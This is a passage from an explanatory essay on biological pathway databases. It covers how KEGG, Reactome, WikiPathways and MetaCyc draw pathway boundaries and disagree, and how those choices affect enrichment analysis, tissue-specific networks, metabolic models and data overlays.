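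The program didn't try to read the arrows. Hanspers and colleagues left reactions and other relationships for future work because gene names were the easiest content to extract and the most widely used. Shin and Pico (2023) explain in *Using published pathway figures in enrichment analysis and machine learning* that biologists often use pathway databases in the same way, for the genes alone. An enrichment analysis, for example, tests whether a list of genes from an experiment overlaps with the genes in a pathway more than chance would predict. It doesn't use the arrows, so an SBGN map and a rough sketch with the same gene names would give the same result.

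Other uses, such as building Boolean models with CaSQ, require the arrows. *pathCLIP*, a 2023 paper, describes a program that learns from images and text together to identify genes and the relations between them in published figures. If such programs became reliable, biologists would have less need to draw in a standard notation for computers. But a program can't recover a distinction that the author never drew, such as the one between AND and OR.

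### A test of learning and inference

A fairly simple experiment could test the two claims that lack evidence. Researchers would invent a pathway with made-up protein names, so that nobody could answer from memory, and draw it three times with the same reactions and layout. One version would use ordinary arrows without a key, another would use ordinary arrows with a key, and the third would be an SBGN process description. Readers assigned at random to each version would then do three things:

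1. State what selected lines mean, which would test whether readers actually agree on the symbols.
2. Practise until they got nine out of ten such questions right, and take the test again a month later, which would measure how easily they learn and remember the notation.
3. Predict what would happen if someone removed a protein or blocked one of its phosphorylation sites, which would measure inference.

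The version with a key matters because an ordinary drawing with a good key may be just as clear as SBGN. A standard helps most on the next map, because SBGN readers can reuse what they learned while the others need a new key. Each reader should therefore get a second pathway, with a different key for those using ordinary arrows.

Suppose 60% of people given the ordinary drawing and key correctly predict the effect of removing a protein, compared with 75% of people given the SBGN map. If each person answered one question, the researchers would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer people if each answered several questions. Liu recruited far more students than this by offering a little course credit. The researchers should also test working biologists, who are SBGN's intended users but are harder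 to recruit.

They could also add an activity flow map. In the U0126 example, readers of the activity flow map should be faster at predicting what the drug does, while readers of the process description map should be better at predicting what happens if one phosphorylation site is blocked.

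## Where one pathway ends and another begins

Anyone who draws a pathway has to decide where it ends, and no notation has a rule for this. Glycolysis, for example, ends with pyruvate. An enzyme complex converts pyruvate into acetyl-CoA, which enters the citric acid cycle. *Critical assessment of human metabolic pathway databases* (Stobbe, Houten and colleagues, 2011) compared where five databases placed this reaction. KEGG listed it in the citric acid cycle, two others listed it with glycolysis, and the remaining two listed it in a separate pathway.

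If pathways are units in nature, at least some of these curators were wrong. Pathways may instead be groupings made for convenience, like the chapters of a textbook, in which case none of the curators was wrong. Even then, biologists who sort their results by pathway may reach different conclusions depending on which curators' groupings they use.

### Who sets the boundaries

A single laboratory curates KEGG from published papers. Altman, Travers and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic comparison of the MetaCyc and KEGG pathway databases*, describe its maps as mosaics that combine reactions from many organisms and several processes. The map for cysteine and methionine metabolism, for instance, covers how all kinds of organisms make these two amino acids and convert them into other compounds. KEGG also has smaller units called modules, but Karp, Midford and colleagues (2021), in *Pathway size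 matters*, counted only 348 metabolic modules at the end of 2019.

Reactome's curators group single reactions in human cells into pathways, which sit inside larger pathways. In *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026), a user goes from "Metabolism" through "Carbohydrate metabolism", "Glucose metabolism" and "Glycolysis" to one reaction that splits a sugar. Users can therefore choose among several boundaries. *Advancing curation of viral life cycles, host interactions, and therapeutics in Reactome* (2025) reports that PhD-level scientists write the entries and experts in each field review them. In September 2025, Reactome had 2,825 pathways under 29 broad headings (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, 2025). In June 2026, it had 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 of the roughly 20,500 human proteins.

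WikiPathways relies on a community of researchers, so whoever draws a pathway largely decides its boundary. At one point WikiPathways had two equivalent pathways for Wnt signalling. *MR-link-2*, a 2025 genetics paper, extracted 4,871 conversions among 3,795 compounds from the human pathways in WikiPathways, not counting signalling.

In 2018, the average pathway had 90 genes in KEGG, 50 in Reactome and 42 in WikiPathways (Domingo-Fernández, Hoyt and colleagues, 2018, *ComPath*). KEGG differs more from MetaCyc, a database of metabolism in many organisms. Altman and colleagues, who work on MetaCyc, found an average of 4.4 reactions in its basic pathways and 28.8 on a KEGG map. MetaCyc has eight separate pathways for making methionine and four for making cysteine, and KEGG's curators would put all of them on one map. Yet the two databases had almost the same number of reactions in pathways, 6,348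 and 6,174, so the difference in size comes mostly from how finely the curators divided the reactions into pathways.

The ranking also depends on what people count. Wieder, Frainay and colleagues (2021), in *Pathway analysis in metabolomics*, counted only small molecules and dropped human pathways with fewer than three of them. By that count, the typical pathway in HumanCyc, MetaCyc's human counterpart, was larger than the typical pathway in KEGG.

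### How much the databases agree

Stobbe and colleagues compared KEGG, Reactome, HumanCyc and two reconstructions of human metabolism, Recon 1 and the Edinburgh Human Metabolic Network (EHMN). They counted two reactions as the same if all the starting materials and products matched, ignoring water, electrons and hydrogen ions. Of the 6,968 different reactions in the five databases, only 199 (3%) were in all five.

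| Item | In all five | In at least three | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 13% | 42% | 30% |
| Enzyme classification numbers | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| Compounds | 9% | 21% | 67% |
| Reactions | 3% | 14% | 70% |

A five-way comparison is strict, because a reaction counts as shared only if all five databases include it. Pairs of databases shared between 11% and 28% of their reactions. KEGG and EHMN had the highest figure, but EHMN's makers had used KEGG as a starting point. Stobbe, Swertz and colleagues (2013) note in *Consensus and conflict cards for metabolic pathway databases* that two networks of yeast metabolism shared somewhat more of their reactions, at 36%.

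Stobbe and colleagues calculated the 3% figure by pooling each database's reactions regardless of pathway, so it isn't evidence about pathway boundaries. Their separate comparison of the citric acid cycle is more relevant. Biochemists have known this pathway since the 1930s, but only 5 of its 30 reactions were in all five versions. Different boundaries helped explain 14 of the 25 mismatches.

Signalling pathways have the same problem. Soh, Dong and colleagues (2010), in *Consistency, comprehensiveness, and compatibility of pathway databases*, compared KEGG, WikiPathways and the commercial database Ingenuity. They divided the number of shared genes by the size of the smaller version of each pathway, and got 0% to 88%. For pairs of genes that interact directly, the range was 0% to 61%. KEGG's apoptosis pathway had 89 genes and Ingenuity's had 169, with 33 in common. That is 37% of the smaller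 set, but 15% by Stobbe and colleagues' method, which divides by the 225 genes in the two sets combined. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

For *ComPath*, Domingo-Fernández and colleagues tried to match every pathway in KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways by hand, with some help from software. They found only 21 pathways with an equivalent in all three. They found many more cases in which one pathway was part of another, including 247 between KEGG and Reactome. Even when they counted these, about 70% of Reactome's pathways had no match in either of the other databases.

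The 21 equivalent pathways also differ in content. In their later work on PathMe, Domingo-Fernández and colleagues scored the overlap between versions of each pathway from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the smaller version always lies entirely within the larger). The cell cycle scored 0.70, the citric acid cycle 0.33, and mismatch repair, which corrects errors in DNA, 0.08. One pathway scored 0, but only because two of its source files lacked information the software needed.

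### Naming, scope and real conflict

Some of these mismatches occur only because the comparison failed to recognise the same thing under two names. Stobbe and colleagues matched compounds using identifiers from four chemical databases, but at least a quarter of the compounds in each database other than KEGG had none of these identifiers, so the team also had to compare names and formulas. To estimate how many matches such comparisons miss, Altman and colleagues searched KEGG by hand for equivalents of 68 MetaCyc reactions that seemed to have none, and found them for nine (13%). They had already done a lot of manual matching, so a more automatic comparison would probably miss more.

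Curators also describe the same chemistry in different amounts of detail. Recon 1 and Reactome turn citrate into isocitrate in one step, while KEGG and HumanCyc take two, through an intermediate compound. EHMN includes both versions. For one enzyme that works on many similar fats, EHMN lists 62 reactions, while HumanCyc and Recon 1 list two each. In an earlier comparison of three other reaction collections, the overlap rose from 21% to 67% when the researchers excluded one collection's variants with alternative starting materials.

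Differences in scope explain little of the disagreement among the five databases. EHMN, for example, has over 2,000 reactions for transport and fats, many of which the others lack. But when Stobbe and colleagues compared only six core areas of metabolism and left out transport, the share of reactions found in all five databases rose only from 3% to 4%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the overall disagreement is about biology. The citric acid cycle gives a rough idea. Of its 45 genes, 29 were missing from at least one database. Stobbe and colleagues could explain all but ten of these by differences in the reactions or by obsolete identifiers. Three of the ten make proteins that work outside the mitochondrion, the cell compartment where the cycle takes place, so their inclusion may be a mistake. Another of the ten makes part of a similar but different enzyme complex.

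This suggests that perhaps a third of the disagreements about genes in this pathway are errors or real conflicts. The true share could be higher, because a difference in the number of steps may reflect a dispute about how the reaction works, and software can't tell when it does.

In 2013, Stobbe and colleagues suggested comparing genes and enzymes to judge whether two differently described reactions are the same. A curator who describes a reaction in less detail will usually still assign it to the same gene and enzyme. For example, Recon 1 lists the product of one reaction as "ornithine", while Reactome lists it as "L-ornithine". The gene and the enzyme number are the same in both, so the reactions are probably the same. If the genes or enzymes differ, someone should check the original experiments.

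### Enrichment analysis

Boundaries matter most in enrichment analysis, in which biologists compare the genes from an experiment with those in a pathway. Suppose an experiment measures 100 genes and finds that 10 changed their activity. Three of those 10 belong to a five-gene pathway.

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five genes from 100, and 499,752 of them include at least three of the ten altered genes. The probability of such a result by chance, the p-value, is therefore 499,752 / 75,287,520, or about 0.007. In general, if N is the number of genes measured, K the number altered, m the number in the pathway and k the number that are both, the p-value is the sum of

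C(K, i) × C(N − K, m − i) / C(N, m)

for every i from k upwards, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Now suppose that another database has the same five genes in a pathway of 20.

| Pathway | Altered genes in it | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 genes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 20 genes, including those 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.32 |
| The same 20 genes | 6 | 2 | 0.004 |

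In the second row, none of the 15 extra genes has changed, and the result no longer looks significant. In the third row, three of the extra genes have also changed, and the larger pathway gives the stronger result. Including more genes in a pathway weakens the evidence for a change confined to a few of them, but can reveal a change that extends beyond the smaller pathway.

The p-value also depends on N. If the biologist counted 900 more genes that the experiment could not have detected, the p-value in the first row would fall from 0.007 to 0.000007. Wieder and colleagues found that this mistake produced many false positives in real data on small molecules, and that it is the default in many programs.

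Karp and colleagues ran the calculation on real pathways from the bacterium *E. coli*. EcoCyc, MetaCyc's counterpart for that organism, has a cysteine pathway with 3 genes, while the closest KEGG map has 34. If all three genes change, the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with EcoCyc and 8 × 10⁻⁶ with KEGG. In their most extreme case, the two p-values differ by nine orders of magnitude.

The paper comes from the team that runs EcoCyc, and these examples favor EcoCyc. Their p-values assume that every altered gene belongs to the small pathway, which is the best possible case for a narrow boundary. Both p-values in the extreme case are also far below any threshold a biologist would use. A more useful comparison covers 69 matched pairs of pathways, in which KEGG's version had on average about 3.5 times as many genes. In 46 of the pairs, KEGG's version typically needed more altered genes to reach significance.

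Large maps are also hard to interpret. Karp and colleagues identified 21 processes on KEGG's map of glycine, serine and threonine metabolism, including some that make these amino acids, some that break them down, and photorespiration, which occurs in plants. If the map comes out as significant, a biologist can't tell from that result which process has changed. One altered gene in each of several processes could make the map significant, even if no single process has changed much.

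Mubeen, Hoyt and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Pathway Database Choice on Statistical Enrichment Analysis*, tested the effect on data from cancer patients, using only pathways that ComPath's curators had judged equivalent. In prostate cancer, Notch signalling was highly significant with Reactome's version of the pathway and not significant with KEGG's or WikiPathways'. The pathway that makes thyroid hormone showed the same pattern in liver cancer.

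Some results pointed in opposite directions. TGF-beta signalling appeared more active in liver and kidney cancer with KEGG's version of the pathway and less active with WikiPathways' version, using a method that also takes the arrows into account. A simpler method gave a similar contradiction for DNA replication in liver cancer, but that example is weak because none of the three results was significant.

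Mubeen and colleagues recommend using several databases or merging them. In breast cancer, however, all three versions of Notch signalling appeared more active than normal, while their merged version appeared significantly less active. Merging adds genes from every source, so it creates a new boundary that isn't necessarily a compromise between the existing ones.

Few biologists seem to make these comparisons. In early 2019, Mubeen and colleagues found 27,713 papers that mentioned both KEGG and pathway enrichment, compared with 3,765 for Reactome and 651 for WikiPathways. Pathway boundaries also change over time. Reactome's curators update the database every three months, and Li and colleagues advise users to record the version because an update can change the results.

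### Useful boundaries

A pathway boundary can be useful even if it doesn't follow a natural division. Altman and colleagues concede that KEGG's large maps are better than MetaCyc's small pathways for seeing all the reactions that might affect a compound. Small pathways are better for showing what happens in one organism. KEGG's methane map, for instance, has 23 reactions marked as present in *E. coli*, which does not produce methane.

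Boundaries also matter less if the underlying network doesn't depend on them. In Reactome, the product of a reaction in one pathway can be the starting material for a reaction in another, so a user can follow the chemistry across the boundary. *EHMN 2026*, the new version of the Edinburgh network, uses Reactome's pathways as labels. Only 61% of its curated metabolic reactions have such a label, but the rest are still part of the network.

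The choice of boundaries may hardly matter for some purposes. Mubeen and colleagues also used pathway scores to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, identify types of tumour and predict survival, and the choice of database had no significant overall effect on any of these tasks. These tests were not very sensitive, though, since distinguishing tumours from normal tissue was so easy that results were almost perfect with every database, and predictions of survival were only slightly better than chance.

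MetaCyc's curators try to make pathway boundaries less arbitrary by considering whether evolution has conserved a group of reactions together, whether the cell regulates them together, where stable compounds connect to many other reactions, and how the literature divides them. The first two criteria best support the idea that pathways are natural units, because a cell switches some sets of enzymes on and off together regardless of how curators group them. The last criterion mostly preserves earlier biologists' habits. The rules also produce some odd results, such as the 17% of MetaCyc's basic pathways that have only one reaction.

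Software can also group pathways by the genes they share. Soh and colleagues similarly matched pathways between databases by their interacting genes, but the software paired colorectal cancer with a pathway that detects microbes, and type II diabetes with insulin signalling. Matching by name and then checking by hand worked better. Two different pathways can share many parts because the same proteins take part in many processes.

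Domingo-Fernández and colleagues therefore use shared genes only to suggest matches. Users of the ComPath website then vote on them, and the site accepts a match when votes in favour exceed votes against by more than three.

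## Whether a pooled map describes any actual cell

KEGG's maps mix reactions from many organisms, and maps of human cells have a milder version of the same problem. An aggregated network pools interactions from different tissues, cell lines and experiments, so some of its routes may not exist in any cell. A context-specific network, like an attribution graph for a single prompt, includes only the interactions present in one setting.

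Suppose protein A activates B only in liver cells, and B activates C only in neurons. Both findings are correct, so both arrows belong on the pooled map.

| | Liver cell | Neuron | Pooled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A activates B | Yes | No | Yes |
| B activates C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Route from A to C | No | No | Yes |

A reader of the pooled map would predict that a drug that inhibits A makes C less active. In a liver cell, the drug would affect B but not C, and in a neuron it would affect neither. The drug could affect C only if B travelled from the liver to the neurons, as a hormone might.

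The longer a route on the pooled map, the less likely a given cell is to have all of it. If a cell had each edge with an independent probability of 50%, it would have, on average, a quarter of the two-edge routes and a sixteenth of the four-edge routes. Real edges tend to be present or absent in groups, so the number of missing routes depends on which edges vary.

### How much networks differ between cells

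Bossi and Lehner (2009), in *Tissue specificity and the human protein interaction network*, combined known protein interactions with data on gene expression, the amount of RNA or protein that cells make from each gene. They concluded that most proteins found in every tissue also bind partners found in only a few tissues. But they inferred which interactions occur in each tissue rather than observing them there.

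Huttlin, Bruckner and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Proteome-scale Networks Reveal Cell-specific Remodeling of the Human Interactome*, measured protein interactions in two human cell lines, 293T from an embryonic kidney and HCT116 from a colorectal cancer. They tagged one protein at a time (the "bait"), pulled it out of the cells and identified the proteins that came with it. They used 10,128 baits in 293T cells, which gave 118,162 interactions, and 5,522 baits in HCT116 cells. Only about half of the interactions they could have detected in both lines appeared in both.

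Some of that difference is noise. When the team repeated the experiment for 999 baits in 293T cells, the typical replication rate was only 60%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one describes whole networks and the other a typical bait. Still, much of the disagreement would probably have appeared even between identical cells.

Among 912 known complexes, the typical complex had all its detected interactions in both cell lines. The edges that varied were mostly those linking complexes to one another. Edges that lay on many of the network's shortest paths were less likely to be shared, so a reader who traces a long route through a pooled map will tend to cross the least reliable edges.

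Cell lines differ from cells in the body. 293T cells, which were derived from human kidney, contain a viral protein that binds and disables p53, a protein that helps control cell division and DNA repair. A network from these cells describes an actual cell, but perhaps not one found in a human kidney.

In *A tissue-specific atlas of protein–protein associations enables prioritization of candidate disease genes*, Laman Trip, van Oostrum and colleagues (2025) instead collected protein measurements from patients' tissue, using 5,726 tumour samples and 2,085 samples of nearby healthy tissue. The amounts of proteins in the same complex tend to rise and fall together from one person to the next, because cells make them in fixed proportions and often break down any excess. The team used this pattern to score 116 million pairs of proteins across 11 tissues. A high score indicates an "association",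 which need not involve physical contact.

They also compared healthy and tumour samples from the same tissue, which shows how much two networks differ when the tissue does not.

| Associations in one tissue | Also likely in the other samples from that tissue | Also likely in a different tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (score above 0.5) | 46.3% | 32.9% |
| Confident (score above 0.8) | 90.2% | 54.6% |

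The confident associations are better evidence of real variation, because nearly all held up within a tissue but little more than half did between tissues. Laman Trip and colleagues estimate that over 25% of likely associations are tissue-specific. But they got this figure by adding the lower quartile of one estimate (18.8%) to the upper limit of another (7%), so "over" is too strong.

Of the associations likely in at least one of a pair of tissues, the pair shared 74% of those within known complexes but only 32% of those in signalling. Laman Trip and colleagues acknowledge that their method may simply work better on stable complexes. Washburn (2016) points out in *There is no human interactome* that even complexes are not completely fixed, since a related protein can replace one member in different cell types.

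Networks also change within one kind of cell. *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions illustrates the dynamic nature of cell-cycle and DNA repair regulation* (2026) mapped genetic interactions, in which losing two genes together has an effect that would not be expected from losing each one alone. The maps were made with and without a drug that blocks ATR, a kinase involved in DNA repair. Scores in the two maps had a correlation of only 0.42, and many pairs of genes interacted in just one condition. A network for "the neuron" or "the liver cell" may therefore still pool several states.

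### Filtering by gene expression

The simplest way to build a context-specific network is to delete parts of a pooled one:

1. Measure how much RNA or protein a tissue makes from each gene.
2. Choose a threshold and treat every gene below it as absent.
3. Delete the absent genes and their edges.

The expression threshold for including a gene in a tissue network can be very low. *Genes associated with genetic and rare lung diseases and the risk of lung cancer* (2026) used tissue networks from the FunCoup 6 database, which keep any gene with expression above zero.

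*Construction and Analyses of Human Large-Scale Tissue Specific Networks* (2014) describes 30 networks that researchers built by filtering a pooled network by protein expression. It reports that proteins have fewer neighbours in these networks than in the pooled one. Deleting nodes can never give the remaining ones more neighbours, so this result adds little to what is known about tissues.

Filtering would remove the false route from A to C if liver cells made no C and neurons made no A. But if both cell types make all three proteins, the filter keeps the whole route in both. The second case seems to be common. Laman Trip and colleagues attribute at most 7% of the differences between tissues to gene expression. Elsewhere they treat the 7% as a share of all likely associations, in which case expression would explain about a quarter of the tissue-specific ones. Under either interpretation,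 the filter misses most of the variation.

One reason a pooled map may not match an actual cell is that a cell can make several versions of a protein from one gene, and some versions lack the part that binds a particular partner. A filter that only checks whether the gene is active would keep the edge between the two proteins even if the cell made only versions that cannot bind. *Alternative splicing fine-tunes modular protein interfaces to control protein localization* (2026) compared 17,660 known binding sites with data from 75 tissues and cell types to look for versions that lack a binding site.

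Filtering also can't recover an interaction that is missing from the pooled map. In July 2026, Haiyuan Yu's laboratory released data for *Interactome mapping in human excitatory neurons reveals novel drivers in Alzheimer's disease*. The team grew neurons from human stem cells, looked for partners of proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, and found 1,767 interactions, 1,375 (78%) of them new. Earlier maps had come from yeast or generic human cell lines. Some of the new interactions may also occur in other cells where nobody has looked.

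In a University of British Columbia news story, Skinnider, who helped measure protein interactions in mouse tissues, described earlier work as "just predicting what turned out to be low quality networks".

### Extracting a metabolic model

Metabolic networks allow a stricter test, because matter has to balance. Modellers start with a generic model of every known reaction in an organism. They then look for a smaller set of reactions that fits one tissue's expression data and can still run while the cell makes each internal compound as fast as it uses it.

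Integrating transcriptomic data into a biochemical network first requires an expression score for each reaction. Richelle, Joshi and Lewis (2019) explain the usual rules in *Assessing key decisions for transcriptomic data integration in biochemical networks*. An enzyme made of several proteins gets the lowest of their scores. If several enzymes can catalyze the same reaction, the reaction gets either the highest of their scores or the sum. For example, suppose a reaction can use either a complex of two proteins with scores of 8 and 3 or a separate enzyme with a score of 5. The complex scores 3, so the reaction scores 5 if the highest score is used and 8 if the scores are summed. A threshold of 6 would exclude the reaction only in the first case.

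An algorithm then chooses the reactions. Three common ones work as follows:

- GIMME removes every reaction below a threshold and checks whether the model can still do something the user requires, such as grow. If it can't, GIMME puts back the removed reactions that conflict least with the data, according to *Fast Reconstruction of Compact Context-Specific Metabolic Network Models*. In one evaluation, *Systematic Evaluation of Methods for Integration of Transcriptomic Data into Constraint-Based Models* of Metabolism (2014), the threshold was the 25th percentile of expression, and the model had to keep 90% of its maximum growth rate.
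- iMAT sorts reactions into high, moderate and low expression. It then runs as many of the high ones and as few of the low ones as it can. *Integration of expression data in genome-scale metabolic network reconstructions* (2012) notes that, unlike GIMME, it needs no required function.
- INIT weights each gene by its expression in the tissue divided by its average over all tissues, as *Benchmarking Procedures for High-Throughput Context Specific Reconstruction Algorithms* describes. Reactions with unusually active genes are therefore more likely to stay.

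These algorithms can give different results for the same data. This can happen with a chain of three reactions that has no side branches, so either all three run or none does.

| Reaction | Expression in this tissue | Average over all tissues | Level for iMAT | Ratio for INIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | High | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | Low | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | Low | 5 |

iMAT would switch the chain off, because this fits the data for two reactions, while running it fits the data for only one. INIT would probably keep it, since two reactions are far above their averages and the other is only slightly below. GIMME would keep it if the cell needed the end product to grow, and remove it otherwise.

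### How far the method changes the network

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Methods for Tailoring Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, Opdam, Richelle and colleagues (2017) built hundreds of models of four cancer cell lines by combining six algorithms with four expression thresholds and three sets of limits on metabolism. The contents of the models varied substantially. The choice of algorithm had the strongest effect on how accurately a model predicted which genes the cells need to survive.

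Richelle and colleagues tested the earlier step, in which modellers decide which reactions count as active. They applied 20 combinations of rules to data from 32 tissues and got lists of 358 to 3,286 active reactions. Thresholding explained 38.5% of the variation along the main axis of difference among the lists, and tissue explained 15.8%. Tissue explained 73% along the second axis, so the lists still reflected biological differences. But two laboratories with different thresholds could extract liver models from the same data that differ more than one laboratory's liver and kidney models do. The choice between highest score and sum hardly mattered.

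The most important decision was whether to use one threshold for all genes or to compare each gene with its own average across tissues. A single threshold can miss a gene that works at low levels. Comparing with the average can miss a gene that is highly expressed everywhere, because its expression will be below its own average in some tissues unless it is identical in all of them. Two of the rules that used such averages failed to identify the citric acid cycle as active in all tissues.

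The best rule in these tests counted genes above the 75th percentile as active and those below the 25th as inactive. For genes in between, it used each gene's own average. However, the tests counted only the pathways a rule missed, not those it wrongly included.

Some researchers choose thresholds by trying many of them. *A benchmark-driven approach to reconstruct metabolic networks for studying cancer metabolism* (2019) reports generating more than 14,500 models with iMAT alone by varying three settings. Another safeguard is to check that a model can do what cells are known to do. *Integrating Genome-Scale Metabolic Modeling with Machine Learning Improves Gene Essentiality Prediction in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2026) assesses models of 50 breast cancer cell lines on 56 metabolic tasks.

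Better thresholds can't help with reactions that have no known gene. Only 56.7% of reactions in the human model Recon3D have a known gene, according to *Improvement in the prediction power of an astrocyte genome-scale metabolic model using multi-omic data* (2025). An algorithm has to keep or drop the rest based on whether neighbouring reactions depend on them.

### What pooling is good for

The most practical argument for pooling is coverage. Huttlin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments on 293T cells and still used only about half of human proteins as baits. Doing the same for 200 cell types would take about two million experiments.

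Pooling also makes weak signals easier to detect. Wright, Colton and colleagues (2024) compared 45 human networks in *State of the interactomes*. They hid some of the genes linked to a disease and tested whether a program could find them from their closeness to the others. Large networks that combine many sources did best. The rankings were similar for genetic studies published after July 2023, so the result was not just due to the same articles supplying both the networks and the answers. Smaller networks such as Reactome were better for predicting missing interactions.

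Even researchers who build context-specific networks pool data within each context. Laman Trip and colleagues averaged scores from several groups of patients for each tissue, and the averaged scores recovered known complexes better than those from all but one of the individual groups.

Finding disease genes is an easy test for a pooled map, though, because a gene only has to be in the right neighbourhood, and no route has to work from end to end. The same is true of guessing what a protein does. In the comparison of cell lines, only 4 of the 10 partners of the protein ECHDC2 appeared in both lines, but nearly all 10 were from the mitochondrion, so either set would have been enough to identify the right part of the cell. A pooled map is much less reliable for predicting how blocking A affects C.

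In *Enhancing the Prioritization of Disease-Causing Genes through Tissue Specific Protein Interaction Networks* (2012), Magger, Waldman and colleagues object to pooling even for disease genes, because the pooled map is static while diseases affect particular tissues.

Supporters of pooled networks concede that the contents are uneven. Wright, Colton and colleagues found that 73.5% of the 23.6 million interactions in their collection appeared in only one network. Researchers had reported interactions between 80% of the possible pairs among the 266 most cited genes, but only 0.1% among 480 genes with a single citation. Their consensus network, PCNet2.0, keeps the interactions with the most support. This should remove many errors, but it may also remove real interactions that occur in only one kind of cell and so have had few chances to be reported.

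Supporters of context-specific networks also depend on pooled ones. *Methods for Mapping and Analyzing Context-Specific Protein-Protein Interaction Networks* (2026) describes computational methods that refine a global network. INIT needs an average over all tissues, and Laman Trip and colleagues calibrated every tissue's scores against CORUM, a general catalogue of protein complexes. Biologists also need a common list of nodes and edges to identify what one tissue has and another lacks, or to colour the same map with data from different samples.

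The two kinds of network are compatible if each edge on the common map has a record of where researchers looked for it and what they found. Huttlin and colleagues do part of this by marking interactions as present in 293T cells, HCT116 cells or both, and by excluding from the comparison any they could not have detected in both. With such records, software could reject a route from A to C unless at least one kind of cell had both edges. The records would also need a separate mark for "not tested", or a gap in the experiments would look like a difference between cells.

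## Whether measurements are better read on hand-drawn or automatic layouts

Biologists often compare samples by colouring the same map with data from each, which they call an overlay. A gene might be red if its activity rose and green if it fell. Several red boxes in a row suggest that a whole pathway has become more active, but they form a row only because a curator or a program put them next to each other. Many biologists prefer a familiar, hand-drawn layout. Others want software to compute a layout for whatever network they are studying.

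### The steps of an overlay

*Pathview* (Luo and Brouwer, 2013) describes a program that colours KEGG's maps with a user's data. Biologists still use it; *Glycolytic heterogeneity drives metabolic-targeted therapy in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2026), for example, reports using it to show proteins and small molecules on maps that include the citric acid cycle. Pathview's input is usually a list of genes with a log2 ratio for each. A log2 ratio of +1 means a gene's activity doubled between two conditions, +2 that it quadrupled, and −2 that it fell to a quarter.

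Pathview first matches each gene to a node. Laboratories use different identifiers, so it translates 12 kinds of gene and protein identifier into KEGG's. Matching can fail without the reader noticing. *BioEMMA* (Kachnov, Esembaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents software that redraws KEGG's maps for a computer model of one organism's metabolism. The software looks up each KEGG reaction in a table of equivalent identifiers and omits any it can't match to the model. A gap on the map can therefore mean that the model lacks the reaction or that the table lacks an entry. An optional second search, off by default, accepts reactions that share an enzyme number and as few as half of their participants. Kachnov and colleagues warn that this may produce false matches.

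The next step is to choose a colour scale. An example in *node.color* (Luo, 2020), a help page for Pathview, sets a limit of 1 and ten colours from green through grey to red. Each colour then covers a range of 0.2, and a gene that doubled gets the same red as one that rose sixteenfold. Reactome's scale instead stretches from the lowest value in the data to the highest, according to its help page *visualizing gene expression*. If the values run from −2 to +6, the middle colour stands for +2, so a gene that quadrupled looks neutral. Other programs use a cut-off. In an example from *KEGGViewer, a BioJS component to visualize KEGG Pathways* (2014), genes between −0.43 and 0.43 count as unchanged, so 0.42 and 0.44 get different colours.

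An experiment with several time points or conditions needs several colours per node. Pathview can divide each node into strips, one per sample, which makes it easy to compare samples at one node, but the strips are hard to see if there are many. Reactome has a "Play" button that steps through the conditions, so each picture is simple but the reader has to remember the previous one. Its colour scale covers all the conditions, so a given colour means the same value throughout.

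### When one node stands for several genes

Suppose a node stands for two genes, one at +2 and the other at −2. Their average is 0, so the node looks unchanged, although both genes changed fourfold.

This is common, because a KEGG node can stand for up to several tens of genes, according to Luo's own guide to *Pathview*. *How does pathview deal with enzyme with several coding genes?* (Liu, 2014), a doctoral student's question on a support forum, describes an enzyme with three genes, two of which had changed significantly in opposite directions. Pathview gave the node a value of about 0.3. Another enzyme had two genes whose values both fell. The table compares some of the ways Pathview can combine such values.

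| Method | +2 and −2 | −1.22, −0.12 and +1.65 | −1.73 and −4.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (the default) | 0 | 0.3 | −5.84 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.1 | −2.92 |
| Median | 0 | −0.12 | −2.92 |
| Largest change in either direction | +2 or −2 | +1.65 | −4.11 |

Adding log ratios multiplies the changes they represent. In the last column, one gene fell to about a third of its earlier activity and the other to about a seventeenth, but the sum of their log ratios represents a fall to one fifty-seventh. Liu also worried that several small changes could add up to a large one.

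None of these methods accounts for how much RNA the cell makes from each gene. Suppose that the first gene's RNA rises from 100 to 400 units while the second's falls from 1,000 to 250, which again gives +2 and −2. If either protein can do the job alone, and protein follows RNA, the total supply falls from 1,100 to 650. If the enzyme needs one copy of each protein, the supply is limited by the scarcer one and rises from 100 to 250. The same data can therefore mean less enzyme or more, depending on how the proteins work together, and a single KEGG box doesn't show how they do. Researchers who draw intervention results on supernode diagrams face a similar choice when they give one value to several features.

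Ragueneau and colleagues explain that Reactome's new viewer colours each member of a complex separately instead of averaging them, and sorts the colours into a gradient, so a reader can see at once that some members rose and others fell. An earlier version, shown in *Pathway annotation and analysis with Reactome*, blacked out complexes until the user opened them. But Reactome still averages genes when it colours a whole pathway in its overview, so a pathway can be significantly enriched in the user's genes and still look neutral because half of them rose and half fell.

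### What the main tools do

Standard software offers hand-drawn and computed layouts, sometimes in the same program. *PathVisio 3* (2015) describes a drawing program that can also display data. Escher is a popular tool for metabolic maps.

| Tool | Who or what places the nodes | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Pathview | KEGG's curators, or the layout program Graphviz | Colouring genes and compounds on KEGG maps |
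| PathVisio | Whoever draws the pathway, including WikiPathways contributors | Drawing pathways and showing data on them |
| Reactome's viewer | Curators for detailed diagrams, software for the overview | Moving from pathway averages to individual proteins |
| Escher | Usually a person | Showing reaction rates, genes and compounds on metabolic maps |
| MINERVA | Usually the curators of a disease map | Browsing large maps and showing data on them |
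| Cytoscape | A choice of layout algorithms, or the user | Showing almost any data on almost any network |

### The case for drawing by hand

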